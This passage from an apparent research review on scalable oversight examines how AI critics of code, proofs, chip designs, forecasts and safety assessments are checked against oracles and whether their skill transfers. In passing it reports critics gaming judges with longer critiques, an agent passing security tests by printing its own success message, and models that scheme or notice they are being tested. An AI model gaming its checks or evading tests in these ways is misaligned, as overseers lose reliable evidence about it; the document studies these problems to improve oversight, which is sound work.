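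Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, compared human and model judges directly. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known technology, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers wrote the statements and decided which were true, so this experiment had no machine-checkable ground truth. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance.

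The people and models in the study started from very different positions, so the results may not show the difference in reasoning that its title suggests. The models could already answer most of the questions correctly, while about half of the people had a mistaken belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed. Carro and colleagues tried to reproduce the people's position by instructing models to hold such beliefs. Claude Sonnet 4 then chose the true statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. A model following an instruction to believe something false may be harder to persuade than a person who is misinformed.

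The model experiments leave out human biases. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked people hard questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. An AI model answered 75% of the questions correctly. In the first of two studies, 192 people oversaw the model and could question it as much as they liked. Their accuracy rose from about 55% to 71%, still below the model's. Accepting its answer every time would have scored 75%, with a false acceptance rate of 100%.

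Some participants first read arguments for both possible answers. This did not significantly raise their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions where the model was wrong. Recchia and colleagues found this improvement in an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation, though it matches what Kenton and colleagues had seen with model judges.

In the second study, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half received an AI-written list of things to look up. Those with the list got 73% right, compared with 74% for those without it. In both groups, research made people more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong. People apparently looked for support for an answer they already expected to be right.

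The programmers in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues often didn't know what to look for. In 23 of the 71 cases with a hidden defect, they made only general checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to "check" its work. Even when a test revealed the defect, some participants failed to fix it. But the judges in Elasky and colleagues' successful pairings nearly always worked through the critic's claim. A developer who relied on the judges' results would overestimate how much the same critique helps a tired or trusting person.

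### When the overseer cannot confirm the flaw

The results of all these experiments are averages over many kinds of flaw. The gains in Elasky and colleagues' study seem to come largely from showable flaws, such as a program that fails on a particular input, so the study provides much less evidence about machine-only flaws such as the server leak.

A critic can still improve decisions about such flaws if the overseer trusts it. Suppose the critic complains about 80% of flawed programs and 20% of sound ones. An overseer who can't check anything rejects a random half of the programs the critic complains about and accepts the rest. This rejects 40% of the flawed programs and 10% of the sound ones, which is better than accepting everything, but the improvement comes entirely from the critic's ability to distinguish flawed programs from sound ones.

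The judge's score alone doesn't show whether this is happening. In the successful pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of it, but so would a judge that copied every verdict from the critic. The evidence that judges checked the claims comes from the transcripts, and the reported checking rates cover only correct verdicts.

A better measure would be how often the overseer acts on true complaints compared with false ones. Machine-only flaws would supply the true complaints, and the provably harmless decoys from the security experiments could supply the false ones. If overseers act on 60% of each, their judgement adds nothing. If they act on true complaints more often, they may have checked the claims, or true critiques may just sound more convincing. A critic trained to persuade could learn to make false critiques sound that way too, as the long-winded critic in the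 2026 training experiment learned to exploit the judge's preference for longer critiques.

Another option is to divide a claim into pieces small enough for a person to check. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out when this is reliable. The person picks checks that the AI can't predict, rejects the claim as soon as one fails, and accepts it after enough have passed. More checks make a false claim less likely to pass, but also give the person more chances to reject a true one by mistake.

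Suppose a critic backs its claim about the server with a log of 300 steps leading to the leak. If a person misjudges 1% of the steps, they have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of checking a true log without a mistake. Checking only 30 random steps raises that chance to 74%, but the person would then miss a single invented step in a false log 90% of the time.

The method works well when any false claim is likely to fail a random check. For example, a person can check the multiplication of two large tables of numbers with a shortcut that catches a wrong result at least half the time. If the person makes no mistakes, five such tests have at most a 1 in 32 chance of missing an error. Few critiques have such a shortcut. Applying the theory also requires knowing how often people make mistakes on each check, which the study's simulations can't show because a language model played the person.

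## Which domains have an oracle

Most experiments with an oracle come from programming, mathematics, chip design and games, where a machine can often determine whether a flaw is real. It usually can't do that for a legal brief or a report on whether an AI system is safe.

Software testers call this difficulty the test-oracle problem. A tester can generate millions of inputs for a program, but still needs a way to tell which outputs are wrong. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, surveys decades of attempts to automate that judgement. They write that when no automatic check is adequate, the final authority is a person who knows what the program should do. That fallback isn't available when people can't confirm the flaw.

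### Four conditions

An oracle can settle a critic's claims and score the critic reliably when:

1. people agree on a specification for the work;
2. the claim reduces to a finite witness or to a decidable check, meaning a procedure that always ends with a correct yes or no;
3. the check is cheap enough to run many times;
4. the critic can't influence the check.

Mughal and Bilal (2026) use a leap-year function in *LLM-Based Test Oracles* to show why the specification matters. The year 1900 was not a leap year, because a year divisible by 100 must also be divisible by 400 to be one. A test that encodes this rule could look identical to one that encodes a language model's guess at it. Of the 83 studies in their review, just over half describe oracles that reach a verdict without any specification. Such a verdict may be right, but the experimenter has little evidence to offer if a critic disputes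 it. Even a written specification can conflict with the tests, partly because developers often write tests to validate one particular change (OpenAI, *Separating signal from noise*).

For the second condition, suppose a critic claims that a program runs forever on some input. Running it for a day can't confirm this, because it might stop later. But if the critic shows that the program, with no new input and no randomness, returns to exactly the same state after 1,000 steps, then it will never stop. Those steps are a finite witness to the claim, and anyone can check them by replaying them. There is no such witness for a claim that an essay is unconvincing.

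An oracle should be practical to run on many claims, because a few checks give only a rough estimate of a critic's precision. If it confirms 7 of 10 claims, the critic's true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 89%. If it confirms 700 of 1,000, the range narrows to between 67% and 73%. Some claims are quick to make but take years to check. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of proposing a diet of bison and broccoli. A check can also be dangerous. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, points out that the most direct test of a drug is to give it to patients, some of whom may die if it fails.

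The fourth condition rules out checks like the security tests in which an agent's own program printed the success message. A critic can also change the facts a check measures. If a famous analyst wrongly claims that a bank is about to fail, its customers may withdraw their money and make the claim true.

Wei's own list of what makes a task verifiable includes objective truth, fast checks, many checks at once, low noise and a graded score. Wei wants to explain which tasks AI can learn easily, and a graded score matters more for that than for deciding whether a flaw is real. The list has no separate condition about tampering, although training on a check rewards a model for passing it by any means.

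The table applies the four conditions to typical claims in ten domains:

| Domain | Agreed specification | Witness or decidable check | Cheap to repeat | Safe from the critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program behaviour | If someone wrote one | Failing input | Usually | If the critic can't edit the tests |
| Memory safety | Yes | Input that triggers an illegal access | Yes | If the critic submits only an input |
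| Formal mathematics | After a faithful translation | Proof or disproof, if anyone finds one | Yes | If the statement is fixed |
| Chip design | Usually | Failing input sequence | For small designs | Yes |
| Board games | For the rules | Forced win, otherwise an engine's estimate | Usually | Yes |
| Data analysis | For the arithmetic, less often for the method | Rerun with a different result | Usually | If data and code are frozen |
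| Forecasts | If the question defines the outcome | Outcomes of many forecasts | No | Unless the claim changes the event |
| Experimental science | Partly | Repeat experiment, with some chance of error | Rarely | If others run it |
| Legal argument | For citations, less often for interpretation | Misquoted or non-existent case | For citations | For citations |
| Safety assessments | No | For some components | No, and a direct test may be dangerous | Doubtful if AI systems design the tests |

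Memory safety does best because one rule covers every program. Barr and colleagues call a check of this kind an implicit oracle.

Claims within one domain can differ more in how easily they can be checked than the domains themselves do. If a critic says that a brief cites a case that doesn't exist, a search of the court's records shows whether the critic is right. If the critic says that the case doesn't support the lawyer's argument, two good lawyers may disagree. An experimenter should therefore apply the four conditions to each claim.

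### Rerunning and waiting

A partial oracle can settle some claims where no full oracle exists. For data analysis, the simplest one is rerunning the code on the same data. If a paper reports an average income of $52,000 and the rerun gives $47,000, a critic who called the figure wrong has good support.

But a rerun repeats any mistake in the code. If the code counts missing incomes as zero, the average will be too low both times. Mughal and Bilal describe the same weakness in oracles that take a program's current behaviour as the standard, which catch later changes but not existing bugs. A second analysis, written from scratch, can catch such a bug if its author doesn't make the same mistake. Several analyses by the same model provide weaker evidence, since they are likely to share mistakes.

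Forecasts get their answer when the event happens or fails to happen, but a single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong. Suppose a model gives a 70% chance to each of many similar events, and a critic says that 40% would be right. Researchers often score forecasts with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If 40% of the events happen, the two average scores are:

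model: 0.4 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.33

critic: 0.4 × (1 − 0.4)² + 0.6 × (0 − 0.4)² = 0.24

The critic was right, but any one of the events could have suggested the opposite.

Researchers can avoid the wait by asking about past events, a method called backtesting, but the model's training data may already contain the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) gives the example of asking whether a country will enter a recession by the end of 2023. A model trained on data from after that date may repeat the recorded outcome instead of forecasting it, and its score will then overstate its forecasting skill.

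### Checking answers against each other

A third partial oracle compares a program's answers to related questions. Chen, Cheung and Yiu proposed it in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) for programs whose correct output is hard to know. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. On a large map, nobody can easily confirm that a route is the shortest. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from A to C must equal the shortest distance from C to A.

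Their example contains a bug that also shows up on a map of three towns. The road from A to C is 5 km, the road from A to B is 1 km, and the winding road from B to C is 10 km. The program repeatedly moves to the nearest town it hasn't visited and updates the distances to the others. It should keep the shorter of the old and new distances, but it always keeps the new one.

Starting from A, the program correctly records 5 km to C. It then visits B, the nearest town, and replaces the 5 with 1 + 10 = 11. Starting from C, it goes straight to A, the nearest town, and returns 5. The answers 11 and 5 can't both be right, so even someone who doesn't know the true distance can tell that the program has a bug.

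The check doesn't show which answer is wrong, and it would pass a program that returned 11 in both directions even if 11 were wrong. The check also depends on the relation being true. On a map with one-way streets, the two distances may differ, and the check would then reject a correct program.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this method on models whose answers people can't easily judge. In chess, rotating or mirroring a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who is winning. When they rotated and mirrored 200,000 such positions, the engine Leela Chess Zero's evaluation changed by more than 0.5, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, in 0.09% of them. A program that searched for failures found up to nine times as many as random sampling did. A critic could use a position and its transformed version to prove that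 an engine had misjudged at least one of them, without access to a stronger engine.

The same method works on forecasts that nobody can score yet. If a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election, someone could sell a bet on each for 60 cents that pays $1 if that candidate wins, collecting $1.20 and paying out at most $1. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) used such guaranteed profits to measure inconsistency. Models with more consistent forecasts tended to have better Brier scores. The correlation exceeded 0.9 for some checks, such as those on conditional probabilities, but other checks were barely informative.

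Paleka and colleagues then built a forecaster that adjusted its probabilities to make them consistent. It did better on the checks they had optimised, but not on other checks. Its forecasts became no more accurate, even though consistency had been useful for comparing ordinary forecasters. A forecaster with no information can answer 50% to every yes-or-no question, and its probabilities for an event and its opposite will always add up to 100%.

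### Checkable and disputed claims about the same work

A piece of work can pass every check and still be open to serious criticism. Suppose a program recommends whether a court should release a suspect on bail. Tests can show whether it reads criminal records correctly. A consistency check can show whether adding a crime to a record ever makes the program more likely to recommend release. Fluri and colleagues found that this sometimes happened with GPT-3.5-turbo. Neither method can settle whether the program gives too much weight to old convictions, or whether courts should use such a program at all.

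Critiques of ordinary software also mix claims that a test can confirm with claims that it can't. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected roughly half of the test-passing patches, even after an adjustment for inconsistent human decisions. A better test could confirm some of their reasons, such as that a patch broke other code, but no failing input can settle a complaint about style.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, without saying who wrote them. The maintainers accepted only 68%. They reviewed old changes without their usual automated tools, which may explain some of the rejections, but their decisions are too variable to serve as an oracle. If a critic makes ten complaints about a patch and tests can settle four, a precision of 75% applies only to those four.

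### Why safety research is hard to check

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute analyse this problem for AI safety research. They place tasks on a scale from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction they take from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, have clear criteria for success, and experts agree on the answers. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, for example about what a paper's results imply.

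A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. People can recognise a bus in a picture, even though few could define exactly what makes the picture show one. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because people can neither write a reliable test nor trust their impression of the result.

The central example is an overall safety assessment. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI agents helps estimate the probability that the next one is scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. Researchers can't release a dangerous system to see what it does, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or smaller models with planted faults, and judge how much the results reveal about the real system.

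They must also combine the evidence. Suppose ten studies each produce a result that is twice as likely if the system is safe as if it is scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent studies raise the odds of safety to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1, which leaves about a 0.1% risk that the system is scheming. If all ten depend so heavily on the same assumption that they amount to one study, the odds are only 2 to 1 and the risk is 33%. An oracle could confirm every figure in all ten studies without revealing that it was a mistake to treat them as independent.

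Even work that seems clear-cut involves judgment calls. An agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret what it sees. It might also write code that runs perfectly but name the file "scheming_test.py", which could reveal to the other model that it is being tested.

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more hopeful about empirical alignment research, because much of it resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Carlsmith still considers it harder to evaluate than tasks where the goal is to raise a number, and worries more about conceptual research.

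Bowkis and colleagues reply that science owes much of that record to repeated correction. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether" until later experiments and a new theory changed their minds. A mistaken safety assessment could lead a company to release a dangerous system before anyone corrected the mistake. Griffin adds that work on making AI more capable gets safer feedback, because a bad idea eventually produces a poor benchmark result. Carlsmith's optimism seems better founded for single experiments that others can repeat than for a final assessment that has to be right the first time.

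### Substitutes with known answers

To study how people and AI systems handle such tasks, researchers need examples where someone knows the answer. Bowkis and colleagues propose two sources.

One option is to use tasks that experts can judge easily and other people can't. A researcher could ask biologists to label flaws in the design of an experiment, then test whether an AI critic helps lawyers find them. This reproduces the gap in knowledge between an overseer and a more capable AI, and it works even where no machine check exists. The labels come from human judgement, though, so any error the experts share affects the score, and the method can't cover flaws that no expert can recognise.

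The other source is research that scientists completed after the model's training cutoff. The experimenter gives the model the notes and code from an early stage of a project, and later results provide the label. These tasks can include real mistakes that the experts missed at the time, which the first method can't supply. But the later results may be wrong, and projects that ended without a clear answer provide no label. No completed project shows whether an AI system far more capable than people was safe.

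The model also must not learn the outcome any other way. According to *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026), searches limited to older pages still return later material because web page dates are unreliable. Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't work either, since models can't reliably tell when they learned something.

The choice of questions can also give away answers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives the example of a company that shuts down. Journalists then write less about it, so questions based on later news will rarely mention it, and a model could learn that the companies in the questions tend to survive. A collection of completed research projects would have a similar bias if it included only those that led to a publication.

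Human overseers need the same protection, because a specialist may already have read the published result. Each new model with more recent training data also leaves fewer suitable projects. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using weaker models with earlier cutoffs, which leaves more completed research to test them on. However, people are more likely to be able to check a weaker model's critiques themselves.

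## Whether results carry over to domains without an oracle

A critic that finds bugs in programs may or may not find flaws in a legal argument or a safety assessment, where no test can confirm them. Results can "carry over" in three senses, and each needs its own evidence.

### Skill, accuracy and ranking

A critic's *skill* carries over if training in domains with an oracle makes the critic better at finding flaws in domains without one. To show this, an experimenter needs to score the critic in the new domain before and after the training and find that the scores rise, even if they remain low.

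An *accuracy figure* carries over if a measured number, such as a precision of 90%, also holds in the new domain. This is much more demanding, because precision also depends on how many items are flawed and how hard the flaws are to find, so it can change even if the critic's skill doesn't. To test whether a figure carries over, the experimenter has to predict it for several new domains and then check how far off the predictions were.

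A *ranking* of oversight methods carries over if the method that helps overseers most with code also helps them most with legal briefs, even if all the scores fall. Showing that a ranking carries over takes many domains, because one of two equally good methods will win in every domain by chance a quarter of the time with three independent domains, and one time in 32 with six.

*Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) shows that skill can carry over to new tasks even when an accuracy figure doesn't. Its models learned to write programs together with machine-checked proofs that the programs are correct, then attempted three new sets of tasks. Training improved their scores on all three, but they scored highest on the set most like the training data and lowest on the least similar one, which used a programming language and a proof checker that were both absent from training.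 Even there, the success rate at writing verified code rose from 17.2% to 36.6%. However, the models wrote programs rather than critiquing them.

Research on scalable oversight often depends on ranking oversight methods. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, proposed testing these methods on tasks that specialists can do but that unaided non-specialists and current AI systems can't. In their experiment, people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did much better than the assistant alone or people alone. Such a result is useful for supervising later systems if the best methods now are still the best for those systems, which one experiment can't show.

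Critics' rankings may not hold even within programming. A version of CriticGPT without the final search step missed far fewer planted bugs than ChatGPT. But on natural bugs, McAleese and colleagues found that its critiques could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. They attribute this to CriticGPT's greater caution and smaller training budget. The two tests used different measures, so they don't show a clear reversal in ranking. In experiments by Elasky and colleagues, adding a critic helped with both programs and grid puzzles, but only for some pairs of models.

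### Christiano's translation experiment

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to study this problem with existing models. Researchers train a model on questions whose answers people can check, then test it on a kind of question they left out of training. People can check those answers too, but the researchers act as if no one could until the test.

Christiano's main example is a language model that has read a great deal of English and French but few translations. The overseers know only English. With a dictionary and a textbook, they can check the model's claims about the literal meaning and grammar of a French sentence, but not its claim that the author sounds angry. The researchers train the model to answer questions about meaning and grammar, then ask it about tone and have bilingual speakers grade those answers.

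The model already uses tone to predict how French texts continue, so it has much of the knowledge it needs to answer questions about tone. If it answers them badly, it probably hasn't learned to report that knowledge. In most tests of generalization, by contrast, a model may fail simply because the new task is too hard for it.

Christiano did not expect training on meaning and grammar to be enough, and suggested also rewarding answers about tone that are at least plausible. If an overseer asks whether the author is angry or sad and the model replies that "en colère" means "angry", the overseer can reject the reply without knowing French, because it doesn't answer the question. Overseers could also reject answers that clash with the literal meaning of the sentence. Both honest answers and convincing inventions can pass these checks, and the bilingual graders determine which the model has learned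 to give.

Two details of the design apply directly to critics. Christiano wanted only three to five kinds of question, because in real use there will be only a few big jumps from work that people can check to work that they can't. Christiano also recommended comparing a model trained on one kind of question with a model that wasn't, using the same questions of that kind for both. Comparing one model's answers about tone with its answers about grammar would be less informative, since one subject may be harder.

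Christiano pointed out a weakness in the example. The model's training text probably includes honest explanations of French sentences, so the model might do well by imitating them. No such text exists for facts that no person knows. A stricter test would be to have a model explain its own moves in a strategy game when its training text contains nothing about the game.

If results failed to carry over, that would be evidence against the hope that honesty generalizes by itself from checkable questions to uncheckable ones. It would be weaker evidence against methods, such as debate, that use AI to help people check more of the answers.

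### A leave-one-domain-out test for critics

For critics, the kinds of question become domains that have an oracle. The experimenter treats one of them as if it had none:

1. Choose several domains, such as code, proofs, chip designs and chess commentary, and freeze the work in each.
2. Train the critic in all but one of them. Use nothing from the remaining domain to choose the instructions or to decide how confident the critic must be before it reports a flaw.
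3. Write down a prediction for the withheld domain, including the share of flawed items the critic will flag, the share of sound ones, and the order in which the oversight methods will finish.
4. Collect the critic's verdicts and reasons, then reveal the oracle's labels.
5. Repeat the procedure with each of the other domains withheld.

The scores need two comparisons. An untrained copy of the critic shows where it started, and a copy that also trained in the withheld domain shows what was achievable. The share of the achievable gain that carried over is:

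T = (h − b) / (d − b)

Here *b* is the score of the untrained copy, *h* is the score of the critic trained only in other domains, and *d* is the score of the copy trained in the domain being tested. *T* is 0 if nothing carried over and 1 if training in other domains worked as well as training in this one.

Suppose the experimenter trains on code and proofs and withholds chip designs. Mahmud's benchmark of 114 buggy and 114 correct modules would suit this test. Mahmud removed file names and comments that might give the answer away. On balanced sets of programs and proofs, the trained critic flags 90% of the flawed items and 10% of the sound ones, so the experimenter predicts the same rates for the circuits. Then the simulator's labels come out. The numbers here are invented:

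| | Buggy modules flagged | Correct modules flagged | Right verdicts (of 228) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 103 | 11 | 206 (90%) |
| Untrained critic | 100 | 60 | 154 (68%) |
| Trained on code and proofs | 105 | 36 | 183 (80%) |
| Also trained on chip designs | 108 | 12 | 210 (92%) |

Skill carried over in part (*T* = (183 − 154) / (210 − 154) = 0.52), but the predicted 90% accuracy did not. The critic got 80% of its verdicts right, and its precision was 74% (105 out of 141), also below a predicted 90%. With 228 modules, chance could explain a difference of about five points, but not ten or more.

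The invented critic fails by rejecting correct modules, as most of the real reviewers in Mahmud's study did. A critic might learn from programs and proofs to trace each step carefully, which would help it find bugs in circuits. If it still didn't know Verilog's rules, it would also raise false alarms.

Testing whether the ranking of methods carries over would take more data. If showing the overseer one critique scores four points higher than a debate on code and three points higher on proofs, but one point lower on circuits, it is unclear whether the order has changed, because a one-point difference could easily be due to chance.

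The experimenter should also decide before the reveal how to handle doubtful labels, such as the six that Mahmud removed, because looking for them only after a disappointing result would favour the critic.

Withholding chip designs is an easy test, because Verilog is a kind of code. A good result there would be weak evidence about performance on legal arguments. Withholding chess commentary or data analysis would be a harder test, and evaluators should report the scores alongside a measure of how different the withheld domain is from the others. If scores fall steadily as that difference grows, as the success rates for verified programs did, readers should not expect the average to hold for a domain more different than any tested.

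### CriticGPT outside code

The published evidence covers only parts of such a test. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT on code, then applied it to mostly non-code answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique in view, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

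This experiment does test critique in a largely new domain, but the contractors who decided whether the critique was right had just read it. The difference between 6% and 24% could reflect CriticGPT's skill at picking out the worse answers or drawing attention to real flaws, but it could also arise because CriticGPT persuaded contractors of flaws that weren't there.

A control group that read made-up critiques of the same answers could help separate these explanations. If contractors lowered the rating in 15% of those cases, persuasion could account for much of the 24%. The contractors' judgements were also noisy. On ordinary code answers without a known bug, two contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better.

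The result is therefore moderate evidence that some skill carried over. It can't show whether an accuracy figure also carried over, because no oracle labelled the answers. McAleese and colleagues also didn't report the code and non-code answers separately, so the code answers may have contributed a disproportionate share of the confirmed problems.

### Training gains in other domains

Several studies train a model in one domain and test it in another, but most measure how well it solves problems, which is related to critique but not the same. *Critique-Coder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to write programs in four fifths of the examples. In the rest, the model judged whether somebody else's program was correct and was rewarded for the right verdict. Under a lenient rule, a program counted as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests.

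The researchers then gave the model four kinds of logic task, such as puzzles about who lives in which house. Its average score rose from 46.7% before training to 52.8% after. A model trained only on writing programs scored 48.8%, so about two thirds of the gain came from including the critique examples.

Those tasks have answer keys, so every case could be checked. But the model was solving puzzles rather than criticising solutions, and another experiment gives a reason not to equate the two. The model wrote ten programs for each problem, judged each one 64 times, and submitted the one with the most favourable verdicts. This did not improve its results, even though the model had trained on programming. Ruan and colleagues conclude that critique training made the model reason more carefully while writing but did not make it a reliable judge of its finished work.

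Gwak and Ritter (2026), in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*, measured critique directly. They trained a very small model on 30 competition mathematics problems without answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts and for a certain pattern of confidence in its reasoning. Although the model had not trained on critiques, its accuracy in judging other solutions rose slightly, by 1.24 percentage points, but this gain concerns only its verdicts.

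Finding counterexamples is closer to what a critic does. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a model to refute false mathematical statements, using a program to check each attempt. The model improved in real analysis, which made up under 7% of its training, and gained 52 points on a standard set of mathematics problems. The paper presents this as evidence of a skill that transfers. However, all the gains are within mathematics, and some of the 52 points may be recovery from an earlier stage of imitation training, which the paper found had harmed the model's performance.

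None of these experiments includes work that lacks a right answer. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared training on mathematics with training on open-ended conversation, using the same base model and 5,000 prompts for each. A rule checked the mathematics answers. A reward model, which predicts human preferences, scored the conversations. Both versions then took tests of both kinds:

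| | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | Conversation (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Trained on mathematics | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Trained on conversation | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Training on conversation produced 93% of the gain in mathematics that training on mathematics did. Training on mathematics produced 45% of the gain that training on conversation did on one conversation test, and 71% on the other. Transfer from checkable tasks to open-ended ones, which would be more useful to anyone hoping to train critics on oracles, was therefore weaker than transfer in the other direction.

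But the study measured the quality of answers, not critiques, and a language model judged the conversations. Like the reward model, that judge rates how good an answer seems, so the model trained on conversation may have won partly by learning to produce answers that such judges rate highly. Yin and colleagues found that it still led when the scoring discounted length and formatting, but such adjustments cannot show whether its answers were more often true.

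Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained critics directly on creative writing and research reports, where no oracle exists. Language models supplied both the training reward and the test scores. Before training, the researchers compared existing critics of different sizes. A language model given only the critiques rated those from larger critics more highly, but on average these critiques improved the revised text little or no more than those from smaller critics. So even when both measures are imperfect judgements, ranking critics by how good their critiques look can give a different order from ranking them by how much their critiques help.

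### Where critique did not follow other abilities

*Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested how well models of five sizes judged their own answers to mathematics problems and to questions about common misconceptions. Larger models were better at judging their mathematics answers, but every model did about as well as random guessing when judging its answers about misconceptions.

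They suggest that the two kinds of mistake have different causes. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem often comes from a slip, which a second look can catch, whereas a wrong answer about a misconception comes from a false belief, which the model will use again when it checks its answer. This hypothesis is plausible, but the study did not test it separately.

This study tests critique directly. Answer keys and multiple-choice labels provided the ground truth for every case, but they were used to score only the critic's verdict. The models are also old, and none had been trained as assistants, so current models probably do better on these questions. The result shows that a model can critique well in one domain but not in another. The largest model did better than chance on misconceptions when it judged other models' answers, which is some reason to use a critic that doesn't share the beliefs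 of the answer's author.

*Generalization Analogies* (Clymer, Baker and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to addressing Christiano's question. It trained reward models on one set of examples and tested them on a different one, in 69 combinations, to see whether they had learned to judge how well an answer follows instructions. By default they had not, and instead gave higher scores to answers that resembled typical internet text. Methods that read a model's internal representations did better than ordinary training, but still often failed to separate following instructions from other behaviour that accompanied it in the training examples. A reward model gives a score without reasons, so the study tests only the verdict half of critique. Its results are still a warning that a judge can do well in training without learning the intended criterion.

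A critic may raise many false alarms even after training in the new domain. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) trained small models to find the first error in chains of reasoning from 14 subjects, including law and psychology, and tested them on held-out examples from the same collection. The better model got 77% of the flawed chains right but only 36% of the sound ones, reporting errors in the rest. A critic trained only on code may do no better on these subjects.

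### Flaws that have no witness

One argument against transfer is that training with an oracle teaches critics to look for the flaws it can confirm. A critic trained on hidden tests is rewarded for predicting failures. It gets no reward for pointing out that a program solves the wrong problem, and if the program passes its tests, the complaint may even count as a false alarm. In a legal brief, the most serious flaw may be a weak analogy or the omission of a better argument, and no failing test input would demonstrate either.

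CriticGPT gives some support for this argument. McAleese and colleagues report that, during training, it learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. People, not an oracle, supplied those bugs, but the mechanism is the same. A critic stops mentioning errors that its training doesn't reward it for reporting, even if it could find them. Without an oracle in the new domain, nobody would notice the omission.

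The usual argument that results carry over is that mistakes in reasoning are similar across domains. A proof can drop a condition, a program can ignore a case, and a medical review can apply a result for adults to children. In all three, the writer assumes that something holds generally when it holds only under certain conditions. A critic that learned from failing inputs to check whether a claim holds in every case could check the medical review the same way.

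There is partial evidence for this reply. Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *CritICL*, used a language model to label the mistakes that models of different sizes made on mathematics problems. Within one family of models, from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the most common types of mistake were much the same. A large model averaged 59.2% when shown critiques of smaller models' mistakes, compared with 56.3% when shown ordinary worked examples. This shows that types of error carry over between model sizes, but not that they carry over between subjects. LeanPRM's verifier also improved on several outside benchmarks, but all of them were in mathematics.

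A critic's biases may carry over to a new domain along with its skill. The length of a step tends to bias critics that check mathematical reasoning. *CoLD* (2025) describes a correction for this bias and applies it to a critic from *VersaPRM* (2025) that covers many subjects. The correction improved accuracy in economics, biology and philosophy, among others, so the bias was evidently present there too.

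The argument from shared errors works best for slips that any careful reader could make and detect. It works less well for false beliefs, such as the misconceptions, and for flaws that only a specialist would recognise.

### Work without an agreed specification

Another argument is that precision may not be well defined for some complaints. Suppose a critic complains that a review of a new drug gives too much weight to one large trial. Two experienced doctors may disagree about this even after considering all the facts. If half of a critic's complaints are of this kind, a precision of 90% has no clear meaning for that half, because nothing determines which of them are true.

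This is a strong objection to carrying over an accuracy figure. It is a weaker objection to carrying over skill, since a critic can still notice things that both doctors consider relevant, such as that the company selling the drug paid for the trial. A ranking of methods may also carry over if experts agree about which decisions were better, even though they can't agree on how many were right.

Informal work contains some checkable parts. The drug review has sums, quotations and statistics, and an oracle can score a critic's claims about these in the same document as the disputed claims. This avoids generalizing from one domain to another, but still requires generalizing from checkable claims to uncheckable ones. Suppose 40% of a critic's claims are checkable and 90% of those are right, so 36% of all its claims are known to be right. The uncheckable 60% could be all wrong or all right, so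 the precision for the whole document lies somewhere between 36% and 96%. If 90% of the claims were checkable, with the same accuracy, the range would narrow to between 81% and 91%.

To narrow the range further, the experimenter could pick some of the uncheckable claims at random and pay for an unusually thorough review by several experts. If the experts upheld 35 of 50, the estimate for the whole document would be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.78. Because this estimate relies partly on experts instead of an oracle, any mistake they share would affect it. Claims on which they can't agree belong in a separate category.

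### Work that a model has optimised for approval

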